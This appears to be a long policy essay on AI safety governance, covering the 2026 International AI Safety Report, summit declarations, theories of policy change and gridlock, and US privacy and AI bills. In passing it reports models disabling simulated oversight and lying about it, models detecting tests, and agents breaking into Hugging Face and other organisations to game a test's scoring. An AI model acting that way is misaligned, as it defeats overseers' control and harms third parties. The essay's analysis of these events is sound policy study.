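At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments asked for a joint scientific assessment, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains how the second was produced. More than 30 writers worked under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers had full discretion over the text and used the comments where they saw fit.

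The contributors disagree strongly. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to be a "normal technology", was a writer, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both take the risk of extinction seriously, were also senior advisers. Eli Lifland of "AI 2027" informally reviewed material, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent comments.

Governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. Any government can use that process to weaken a sentence, but it can't easily disown the result afterwards. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, needs no such approval, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or supporting government, and it recommends no policies. A government can therefore nominate an expert and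 welcome the report without acting on its findings.

### What the 2026 edition leaves undecided

Bengio and his co-writers describe the range of expert opinion on disputed questions and try to identify the assumptions behind it, rather than voting or averaging their own opinions. The clearest example is their treatment of "loss of control", their term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts consider this implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and his co-writers trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. These are mostly forecasts and causal claims, the same types of premise that dominated the podcast debates about extinction.

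Another year of evidence did not settle how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had called the probability "particularly contested", probably in part because the available evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate from. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quoted that edition's account of the disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk. By the second edition, researchers had seen models in a laboratory disable simulated oversight after being told to reach a goal "at all costs", then make false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested. Bengio and colleagues still judged the evidence insufficient to show whether such behaviour would lead to a real loss of control.

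They also leave open whether AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders, and how fast AI will progress. For 2030, they present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which range from stagnation to faster progress than today. They say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks useless or harmful rules and waiting for proof risks serious damage. Legislators on both sides can cite part of this dilemma to support their position.

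The report also goes out of date quickly, and its evidence stops before December 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already announced shorter updates between editions. The 2026 edition said that agents could not operate autonomously for long periods and that dangerous behaviour seen in laboratories did not appear consistently in deployment. Five months after publication, this was still a fair description of loss of control in the strict sense, but it would not have prepared a reader for the breach of Hugging Face.

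### What governments signed

The declarations from successive AI summits became less specific about severe risks, which suggests that a shared assessment did not lead to shared commitments.

| Summit | Who signed | Severe risks | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible | Build a shared scientific understanding; each country sets its own policies |
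| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and the UK but not China | Models might help make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries and regional blocs, including China but not the US or the UK | No thresholds; a promise to address risks to "information integrity" | Projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs |
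| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, the UK and China | None described | Voluntary tools and guidance |

Governments accepted in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) that frontier AI might be catastrophic, but also that their approaches "may differ". The most precise promise came six months later in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), where ministers planned to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK Government), British officials presented this as the first agreement to develop shared risk thresholds.

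The Paris text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Council of the European Union, 2025), omits the thresholds. Officials circulated it three days before the summit. The scientists may not have been ready to supply thresholds. Even in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before compulsory safeguards are justified. But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because companies had meanwhile set their own thresholds. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing what they would do as their models became more dangerous.

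The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, BBC). The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity (*France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS). Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (*US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Hallam, 2025).

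All three major governments endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) a year later. The number of signatories had tripled since Bletchley, but they agreed to much less. The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration. The signatories endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" and took note of several voluntary projects. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that they had made no concrete commitments.

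This does not prove that the assessment failed. The United States changed presidents three weeks before the Paris summit, the hosts of later summits had their own priorities, and the declarations might have been vaguer without a report. But governments did not commit to more as their scientists described the risks in more detail.

### What political scientists expect from accidents

Politicians can't ignore an accident as easily as a report. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), calls such occurrences focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or suggest that greater harm could follow, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. The public also learns of them at about the same time as officials, which gives those in charge little time to prepare a favourable account.

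The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska is a standard example of an accident that helped to end a political dispute. Congress had argued for over a decade about a comprehensive law on liability for oil spills. One obstacle was whether it should override stricter state laws, a dispute much like the present one over AI preemption. The tanker ran aground in March 1989, and 17 months later the Oil Pollution Act became law and let states keep stricter rules.

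Birkland found that the effect of an event depends on who is already organised around the issue. When two camps are well established, an accident may only give them something new to argue about. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, opponents of nuclear power said it proved the technology was dangerous, while supporters pointed out that the containment building had held.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some accidents lead to laws and others don't. He describes three streams that mostly run separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when an event or a new government gives advocates a chance to join the three, and it usually closes soon. A drug safety bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933 when a medicine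 called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans in 1937. By June 1938, manufacturers had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If no bill had been ready, legislators might have lost interest before anyone wrote one.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones look at a longer period in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy stays nearly the same for years because a small group of officials and interests controls the subject and most people accept how that group describes it. Occasionally a new description spreads, other committees or courts become involved, and policy changes a great deal in a short time. The institutions created during that change remain after the public loses interest.

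Accidents can get too much credit for changes that began before them. Baumgartner and Jones show that nuclear power's public image in the United States had begun to worsen well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and utilities had placed their last orders for reactors of that generation in 1978.

After an AI accident, Kingdon would expect a new law either fairly soon or not until the next policy window. Birkland would expect more attention to AI, but not necessarily agreement. Punctuated equilibrium theory doesn't predict when change will come, so a few months without change can't refute it. This makes it hard to test against events in 2026, though one can look for early signs of change, such as officials describing AI in new terms.

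### The incidents of 2026

The year's main events came close together:

- In the spring, Anthropic gave selected organisations a preview of Claude Mythos, a model whose ability to find software flaws worried officials.
- From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI established on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).
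- On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.
- On August 26, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the July attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in, apparently to find out how the test was scored.
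- In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had also probed US government websites.

The Hugging Face attack meets most of Birkland's conditions, since it was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could happen. It only partly meets the condition that everyone learns of the event at once. The public knew of an attack within days but waited six weeks for a detailed account of what the agents had done. Anthropic's breaches had begun about three months before anyone outside the company heard of them. Even honest companies can influence how the public first understands an accident when they investigate it themselves. A law on incident reporting would shorten the delay.

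### Who changed position

The White House moved towards stricter rules in the spring and away from them by September. In December 2025, President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws, and in March his administration expressed scepticism about detailed rules in a published framework. In early May, after the Mythos previews, it was considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models, according to the National Law Review. Kevin Hassett, who directed the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. A federal testing centre also began signing voluntary agreements with developers.

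The attack that followed in July was stronger evidence of danger than a preview. Yet in mid-September, Axios reported Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On September 29, he promised never to "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

If the White House had been responding only to evidence of danger, it should have been stricter in September than in May. One explanation for why it wasn't is that the May proposal came from a few officials and was never the president's position. Another is that clearance for a model that can find software flaws sounds like a national security matter, but by September the public argument was about slowing down an industry. The published record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

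Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strongly influenced the argument about slowing down with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12. It called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match this commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

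Only one of these men clearly departed from his recent position, although the replies sound like a change of mind across most of the industry. Musk had already signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Amodei had warned of catastrophic risks for years and had asked for a federal transparency law in 2025. He now went further, because coordinating the pace of development is a bigger demand than transparency. Zuckerberg treated a single company's caution as sufficient.

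Altman is the person most likely to have really changed his position. In 2025 he opposed compulsory approval before release, but he later agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". This was partly a return to his 2023 position, and it falls short of accepting licensing again, since a company can let evaluators in and still oppose a law that allows them to stop a release.

Actions that cost money are more convincing than statements. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it paused more in September. It probably lost time to competitors as a result. But the breach had changed its interests as well as its evidence. Another attack could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and a harsher law, so a company that cared only about its income might have paused too.

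Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatures show that these employees were willing to speak publicly about their employers' industry, but not whether the July attack changed their minds. Some may have worried privately since 2022. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher would need to know what the signatories thought before the attack, for instance from an anonymous staff survey. The distinction matters for legislation because sceptics who change their minds increase the number of supporters, while existing supporters who speak up mainly increase the pressure to act.

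### What polls can show

Opinion polls that repeat the same question are better suited to detecting change. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent in August 2023, as people were getting to know the new chatbots. It was still 50 percent in June 2025, even though the models had become far more capable.

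The polls around the 2026 incidents are harder to compare. Gallup asked in 2025 whether people supported safety rules, while the November 2026 exit poll measured how much AI and data centers had affected people's vote, so the difference between the two results doesn't show a change in opinion. Most people also already supported rules in 2025, which left little room for support to rise. The accidents may instead have changed how much voters cared, which is often what legislators want to know.

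A useful pair of polls would survey the same people with the same question in June and in August. The polls would measure support for rules separately from how important people think the rules are, and would include a specific rule, such as an independent audit.

### One incident, several lessons

Both sides could read the July attack as support for what they already believed. Bengio and colleagues consider three conditions necessary for loss of control, which concern an AI's capability, behaviour and deployment. Someone who already feared AI could focus on capability and behaviour: hundreds of agents had worked together on an attack that nobody had asked for, and OpenAI did not discover that it was responsible until a week after the attack ended. A sceptic could focus on deployment: people had failed to isolate the agents properly, the damage was recoverable, and better engineering could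 prevent a repeat.

Both descriptions are accurate. The people giving them assign different likelihoods to the same evidence, so under Bayes' rule it can push their views further apart. METR's finding about motive can also be read in two ways. A sceptic may be reassured that the agents were pursuing a test score and nothing sinister. A worried researcher may answer that this is the problem, since the agents did serious harm in pursuit of a trivial goal.

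If the sceptic is right that poor isolation caused the attack, a law could require proper isolation and an outside check on it. People who disagree about superintelligence could support that rule, and it would cost developers less than a licence. The attack may therefore have made some modest rules easier to defend without changing anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction.

Governments also draw different lessons from the same accident. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011, Germany closed eight reactors within months and decided to give up nuclear power by 2022, although its government had extended the reactors' lives only the year before. Britain went ahead with plans for new reactors. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that was gaining votes, so political conditions already favoured a phase-out when the accident happened, as Kingdon's theory requires.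 In the United States, bills existed and voters were worried at the time of the July attack, but the president opposed compulsory rules.

### What a comparison group would add

It is hard to tell which of the events after July the attack caused, because the same months also brought more capable models, a midterm election campaign, heavy spending by AI groups and growing anger about data centers. Isolating the attack's effect would require knowing what would have happened without it.

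Researchers often approximate this with a group that the event did not reach. They take the change in the exposed group and subtract the change in the other:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose support for compulsory audits rose from 50 to 58 percent among people who had heard about the attack, and from 45 to 50 percent among people who had not. The estimated effect of hearing about the attack would be 3 points, not 8, because support also rose 5 points among people who had not heard about it. Even the 3 points would be doubtful, because people who follow AI news would also have heard about other developments, and may react to those developments differently from other people.

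If an event happens to occur while a survey is under way, researchers can compare people who answered in the days before it with those who answered in the days after. This works well if the two groups are otherwise similar and nothing else important happens in between. But it measures an immediate reaction and can't show whether that reaction lasts until a legislature votes.

Neither method helps much with the most influential people, because there are only a few frontier developers and one White House, and all of them learned about the attack within days of each other. For them, the best available evidence is whether they had committed in advance to what would change their minds. OpenAI and Anthropic had published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders could check whether they acted when a model crossed one. Legislators and campaigners seldom make such commitments, and after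 an accident almost anyone can say it confirmed what they expected.

By December 2026, only five months had passed since the attack. The law that followed the Exxon Valdez spill took 17 months, and the drug law of 1938 took about eight, even with a bill already pending. The lack of a federal AI law at the end of the year is therefore weak evidence that the accidents had no effect.

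## Why rules with majority support can fail to pass

A bill can have majority support and still never become law. In July 2022, a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a data privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Political scientists explain such failures by asking who must consent to a new law and whether each of them would prefer it to existing law.

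### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or group that must agree before existing policy can change. Some, such as the US president and the two chambers of Congress, get their veto from a constitution. Others are coalition parties, which can bring down the government if it ignores them.

Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their views move further apart. It also becomes harder when each veto player's members agree among themselves, because fewer of them can be won over. But a third veto player doesn't make change harder if its views lie between those of the first two, because any bill that both of them prefer to existing law will suit the third as well.

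Tsebelis later tested the theory on Western European laws about working time and working conditions from 1981 to 1991. Governments whose coalition partners were further apart passed fewer significant laws, as he expected. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* objects that politicians deal with each other repeatedly, so a party can give way today in return for a concession next year. Some countries may therefore be good at both keeping their promises and changing policy when they need to.

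Control of the schedule can also act as a veto. The Speaker of the House decides which bills reach the floor, and so can block a bill despite having no constitutional power to reject it. A majority of members can force a vote by signing a petition, but they rarely do, because members of the Speaker's party would have to defy their own leader.

### The gridlock interval

Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the decisive vote in Congress is usually the 60th Senate vote, which ends a filibuster (an attempt to block a bill by prolonging debate), or the vote that completes the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. A bill with simple majority support can therefore still fail.

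Suppose senators differ only in how strict they want AI rules to be, on a scale from 0 for no rules to 10 for a ban. The middle senator wants 5 and the president wants 2. Three other senators matter:

- The 34th most lenient senator wants 3. Supporters of a stricter law need this vote to override the president.
- The 41st most lenient wants 4. Supporters of a stricter law need this vote to end a filibuster.
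- The 60th most lenient wants 6. Supporters of a looser law need this vote to end a filibuster.

If existing law stands anywhere from 3 to 6, a range called the gridlock interval, no other law can replace it. A stricter law would make the senator at 3 worse off, and a looser one would make the senator at 6 worse off. If the law is at 3, most senators would prefer 5 but can't pass it.

Outside the interval, the size of the possible change depends on how far existing law is from what legislators want. If the law is at 2, the senator at 3 will accept anything up to 4, so Congress can make only a modest change. If it is at 0, the same senator will accept anything up to 6, so Congress can move it to 5. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the theory implies that moderate policies are hard to change, but that when policy does change, the change is often large.

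The lecture uses family leave as an example of gridlock caused by a veto. President George H. W. Bush twice vetoed bills that would have given workers unpaid leave to care for a baby or a sick relative. The Senate voted to override the second veto in 1992, but the House did not. Bill Clinton signed a similar bill in February 1993, two weeks after taking office. Supporters didn't need to persuade their opponents because the election had replaced the president.

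Krehbiel also concludes that divided government matters less than people think. Gridlock is common even when one party controls Congress and the presidency, and the coalitions that pass laws usually include members of both parties. Later research that tested the two decisive votes separately found that both help explain lawmaking since the Second World War, although the filibuster explains little before the 1970s. The same formal rules can therefore have different effects as senators change how they use them.

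### Why a national rule can create room for a deal

The gridlock model assumes that legislators care only about how strict a law is. In disputes over preemption, they also care about whether one rule applies everywhere, which can allow a deal that would otherwise be impossible.

Suppose two parties, A and B, can each block a federal bill. On the same scale, A's ideal bill is at 3 and B's is at 8, and each prefers outcomes closer to its ideal. If existing law stands at 1, A is 2 points from its ideal and gains from any bill between 1 and 5. B also gains from all of those bills, so the two have a wide range of bills to negotiate over.

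Now suppose state laws have raised the existing level to 5. A wants a looser rule and B wants a stricter one, so no federal bill would be an improvement for both. But if a single national rule would save A the equivalent of 2 points in compliance costs, A will accept any level up to 7. Bills between 5 and 7 then become possible, and B can get a stricter law than the existing state laws.

A federal floor removes most of that saving. If only half a point remains, A will go no higher than 5.5. Under a ceiling, B loses the chance to strengthen state laws later. If B values that chance at 1 point, it will reject anything below 6.

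| Situation | A accepts | B accepts | Possible bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law at 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |
| State laws at 5 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 10 | None |
| State laws at 5; national rule saves A 2 points | 0 to 7 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 7 |
| The same, but a floor saves A only 0.5 points | 0.5 to 5.5 | 5 to 10 | 5 to 5.5 |
| Ceiling saves A 2 points and costs B 1 | 0 to 7 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 7 |

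More generally, if *s* is A's saving and *c* is B's loss, a bill *x* has to satisfy

5 + *c* < *x* < 5 + *s*.

A and B can therefore reach a deal only if A values a single national rule more than B values the states' freedom to go further.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out uncertainty and reputation. Neither side knows exactly how strictly courts will apply a law, and either side may reject a good offer because it hopes to win the next election. A legislator who compromises may also look weak to supporters, even if the bill improves on existing law.

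### The privacy bill of 2022

Congress has tried to strike this kind of bargain over data privacy. *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round* (Kerry, 2026) describes a "grand bargain" in which the federal government would override most of the states' comprehensive privacy laws and give people strong protections in return. These protections would include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company themselves.

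In 2019, Kerry sorted the issues in the privacy debate by how complex and how contested they were. He classed preemption and private lawsuits as "endgame issues". Legislators had plenty of model texts for both, so the remaining obstacle was political, and they could resolve it only after settling most other questions.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 came closest to becoming law. Frank Pallone, the House committee's chair, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican, wrote it with the senior Republican on the Senate's commerce committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) shows how carefully they balanced the two endgame issues, which were whether to override state laws and whether to let people sue. The bill would have overridden state laws on the subjects it covered but preserved 16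 categories of state law and specific statutes such as Illinois' law on biometric data. People could have sued starting two years after enactment, but only after notifying officials.

Preemption was the only contentious subject when the committee met on July 20, according to *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, proposed making the bill a floor, meaning that every state could add further rights. The committee rejected her amendment 48 to 8. Most members thought it would undo the compromise, and Pallone said it would leave the country without "a true federal standard". This fits the worked example, in which a floor removes most of what one side gains from a deal.

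The committee then approved the bill 53 to 2, but support was weaker than the vote suggested. Doris Matsui, another California Democrat, said she was voting yes only "for more discussion" and wanted changes before the House voted.

Supporters and opponents of the bill from the same broad movement then wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi. In EPIC's *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer organisations urged her to hold a vote. In *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), Californians for Consumer Privacy called the bill a "Trojan horse" that would weaken rights that almost 9.4 million Californians had voted for, and asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Pelosi sided with the opponents. She said California must be able to keep "the nation's strongest privacy rights", as the Los Angeles Times'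 *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) reported. The bill never reached the House floor.

Part of this dispute was factual. Pallone claimed that no state had a law as strong as his bill, while Pelosi thought the bill would weaken California's law. In the model's terms, they disagreed about whether the bill was stricter than existing law. Settling that question would not have satisfied Pelosi, though, because she also wanted states to be free to respond to new technology.

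Kerry spoke to influential California representatives who were willing to defy Pelosi if the House voted, so the bill probably had a majority there, but it had not yet won over everyone who could stop it. Its chances were worse in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the commerce committee, had complained of "major enforcement holes".

### The attempts of 2024 and 2026

Two years later, Cantwell joined McMorris Rodgers in writing a new bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, which kept the same bargain. This time Republican leaders stopped it. The bill included the preemption Republicans had wanted, but their House majority leader, Steve Scalise, objected to allowing private lawsuits, according to The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition*.

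McMorris Rodgers, who now chaired the committee, had already tried to win over Republicans by dropping a provision against discrimination in the use of personal data. Many civil rights and consumer groups then withdrew their support. The concession did not satisfy Scalise or Speaker Mike Johnson, who met the committee's Republicans without her the evening before the scheduled vote. A staff member cancelled the session five minutes before it was due to start, according to IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*.

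This failure shows a limit of models that place every proposal on a single scale. A privacy bill can be strict on discrimination and lenient on lawsuits, and a change that pleases one side on discrimination may not address its objection on lawsuits. McMorris Rodgers made a change of this kind and lost supporters without removing the veto.

In 2026, House Republicans wrote a third bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. The table draws mainly on *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) by ITIF, a think tank that favours preemption.

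| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override of state privacy laws | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Private lawsuits | Limited | Limited | None |
| New protection against discrimination | Yes | Dropped before the committee vote | No |
| Furthest stage | Approved by committee | Approved by subcommittee | Subcommittee hearing in June |

At the hearing, Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that her party had "really not been included" (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). Pallone also opposed the bill. ITIF defends it as close to what states led by both parties have already adopted, and warns that private lawsuits would bring baseless claims. Another ITIF article, *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026), argues that neither party could pass a privacy law alone, even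 with a majority.

New state laws have made a bargain harder to reach. The number of states with comprehensive privacy laws grew from five when the 2022 bill was pending to 20 by April 2026. More state officials and members of Congress, including some Republicans, now have a state law to defend. For this reason, one observer quoted in CyberScoop's *House Republicans release national privacy legislation* expected that bill's supporters to have trouble with members from Republican states. But Kerry notes that all the state laws except California's follow much the same template, so companies may save less from a national rule than the number of state laws suggests.

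It is hard to say whether preemption or private lawsuits did more to stop these bills. Preemption was the stated reason in 2022, when the committee had accepted limited lawsuits. In 2024, Republican leaders already had the preemption they wanted, and their main stated objection was to lawsuits. But Democrats had little reason to give up state laws without a way to enforce the federal one, and Republicans had little reason to accept lawsuits without preemption, so removing either provision would have lost the bill support elsewhere.

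A narrower bill got further towards agreement in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reports that in June, leading House members from both parties announced a deal on children's internet safety that included privacy provisions, after revisions to meet Democratic concerns about state laws. The announcement does not make the bill law, but it suggests that narrowing a bill's subject can leave fewer people with a reason to object.

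### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union has had a similar problem with genetically modified crops, although deadlock has a different result under its rules. A company that wants to sell or grow such a crop applies for authorisation, and the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then proposes a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it.

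Since November 2014, a decision has needed a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 percent of member states (15 of the 27) with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Approving a proposal and rejecting it both require this majority, so a vote can easily end without doing either. Abstentions don't count toward either side. If a second vote in an appeal committee also fails to produce a qualified majority, the Commission may decide by itself.

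A large majority of EU member states can oppose a proposal and still lack the votes to reject it, as happened with a maize called 1507. In February 2014, 19 of the 28 member states opposed letting farmers grow it, five supported it and four abstained. The voting rule then in force gave each state a fixed number of votes, and the opponents did not have enough. They would have failed under the present rule too, because their countries contained only about half of the EU's population. If Germany had joined them instead of abstaining, they would have met both of today's thresholds.

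Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler examined votes on genetically engineered crops from 2003 to 2015 and found that EU member states repeatedly failed to reach a qualified majority, even after the safety authority had given a favourable opinion. In its own 2015 review, the Commission also found that returning the decision to the Commission, which was meant to be an exception, had become the norm for these crops.

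Monika Mühlböck and Jale Tosun, in a 2018 article on the same kind of vote, look to national interests for an explanation. The governments all had the same safety assessment, but they answered to different voters and farmers. The shared assessment therefore didn't lead them to agree on a decision, much as a shared report on AI risk did not lead governments to make firmer commitments.

When governments deadlock over a crop, the decision passes to the Commission, whereas deadlock in Congress leaves existing law in place. The Commission has usually authorised imports for food and animal feed in these cases, but has been much more hesitant about cultivation. Governments can also avoid blame by abstaining or voting no in response to domestic pressure, leaving the Commission to approve an unpopular product.

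### The opt-out of 2015

In March 2015, the EU changed its law so that member states no longer had to agree about growing genetically modified crops. A government can now ask for its territory to be left out of an authorisation, and this takes effect if the company does not object. It can also restrict or ban a crop after it is authorised, for reasons such as land use, farming policy or economic effects, but those reasons can't contradict the EU's assessment of the environmental risk.

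By that autumn, 17 member states had used the opt-out for their whole territory, as had Wallonia in Belgium and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the UK. Farmers in Spain and Portugal could still grow the one genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised for cultivation.

The opt-out let unwilling countries refuse these crops, but it did not end the deadlock in the votes. In March 2017, governments again failed to reach a qualified majority for or against authorising three kinds of maize. Many opponents with a national ban evidently still objected to the authorisation itself, even though only their neighbours could grow the crops.

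The Commission also wanted to let countries opt out of using authorised food and feed. The European Parliament rejected this in October 2015 by 577 votes to 75, partly because members doubted that it would work in a single market. A government can ban a crop from its fields more easily than it can stop food at borders that have no routine checks. AI models are more like food, since a company can offer the same model online everywhere. States can still set different duties for a developer, but the developer may have to follow the strictest duties for all its customers.

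### What broke two American deadlocks

The US Congress ended a dispute over labels for genetically modified food in 2016, after state law had changed what both sides stood to lose. In 2015, the House had passed a bill to override state labelling laws and leave labels voluntary. A similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016, when it won only 48 of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

Vermont's compulsory labelling law took effect on July 1. Food companies that sold nationwide had to print special labels for Vermont, change their labels everywhere or stop selling some products there. Later that month, Congress passed a law that overrode the state rules but made disclosure compulsory across the country. The Senate approved it by 63 to 30. Companies accepted a stricter rule than they had wanted in exchange for a single national one.

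Many campaigners for labelling opposed the law because it let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package. The compromise needed the votes of 60 senators, so it could pass without these campaigners' agreement. The dispute about what consumers should see continued.

Congress ended a longer deadlock over toxic chemicals in the same year. It had not substantially revised the main federal law since 1976, and states had begun to restrict chemicals themselves. The 2016 reform gave the federal government more power to test and restrict chemicals. It also overrode some future state rules, but it let states keep restrictions adopted before April 22, 2016. The House approved it by 403 votes to 12. Protecting existing state restrictions reduced what opponents of preemption stood to lose, which corresponds to a smaller *c* in the worked example.

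### How much polarisation explains

These cases can't show how common deadlock is, because they are famous partly for being difficult. David Mayhew tried to measure it more broadly in *Divided We Govern* (1991) by counting major federal laws from 1946 to 1990. He found that Congress passed about as many when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both.

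Sarah Binder objected that the number of laws passed means little without knowing how many problems Congress was trying to solve. In "The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96" (1999), she used editorials in the *New York Times* to list the main issues before each Congress, then calculated the share that ended without a law. Deadlock was more common under divided government, when the parties had fewer moderates, and when the House and Senate were further apart politically. In later work, she found that deadlock had risen over half a century and at times affected about three quarters of important issues.

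Under Krehbiel's model, polarisation should have this effect because it tends to move the senators at the two ends of the gridlock interval further apart. But Binder's first study covered only 25 Congresses, and her list of issues depended on one newspaper's judgement. Other things also changed over the same decades, including how often senators used the filibuster, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the rise polarisation caused.

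David Jones found in a 2001 study that polarisation increased gridlock, but by less when one party was close to having enough seats to defeat filibusters and vetoes. Once he accounted for polarisation and seats, divided government had no clear effect. James Curry and Frances Lee found in *The Limits of Party* (2020) that majority parties, though more united than before, still failed on roughly half of their priorities and still passed most of their laws with votes from the other party. Cooperation between the parties is therefore as necessary as before and probably harder.

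Polarisation is therefore a substantial cause of deadlock in general, but it does not explain the first two privacy bills well. Both had sponsors from each party, and the leaders who stopped each bill belonged to the same party as the committee chair who wanted it. The partisan explanation fits the 2026 bill better because one party wrote it alone.

Jones's condition matters for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. A federal AI law will therefore usually need the votes of at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If the president vetoes it, it will need many more Republicans in both chambers to reach the two thirds required for an override.

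## The attempts at a federal AI safety law in the United States, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, and offered no federal safety rules in return. By September 2026, the main proposals in both chambers included federal safety rules, and members of both parties had helped to write them. Members still disagreed about whether states could go further, who should test the models and who could order a company to withdraw a model.

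### From a moratorium to an executive order

Republicans put the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill because senators can't filibuster such a bill, so it needed only a simple majority. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would hold American companies back in their competition with China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the Senate version to federal broadband money, so a state that wanted a share would have had to suspend its AI laws.

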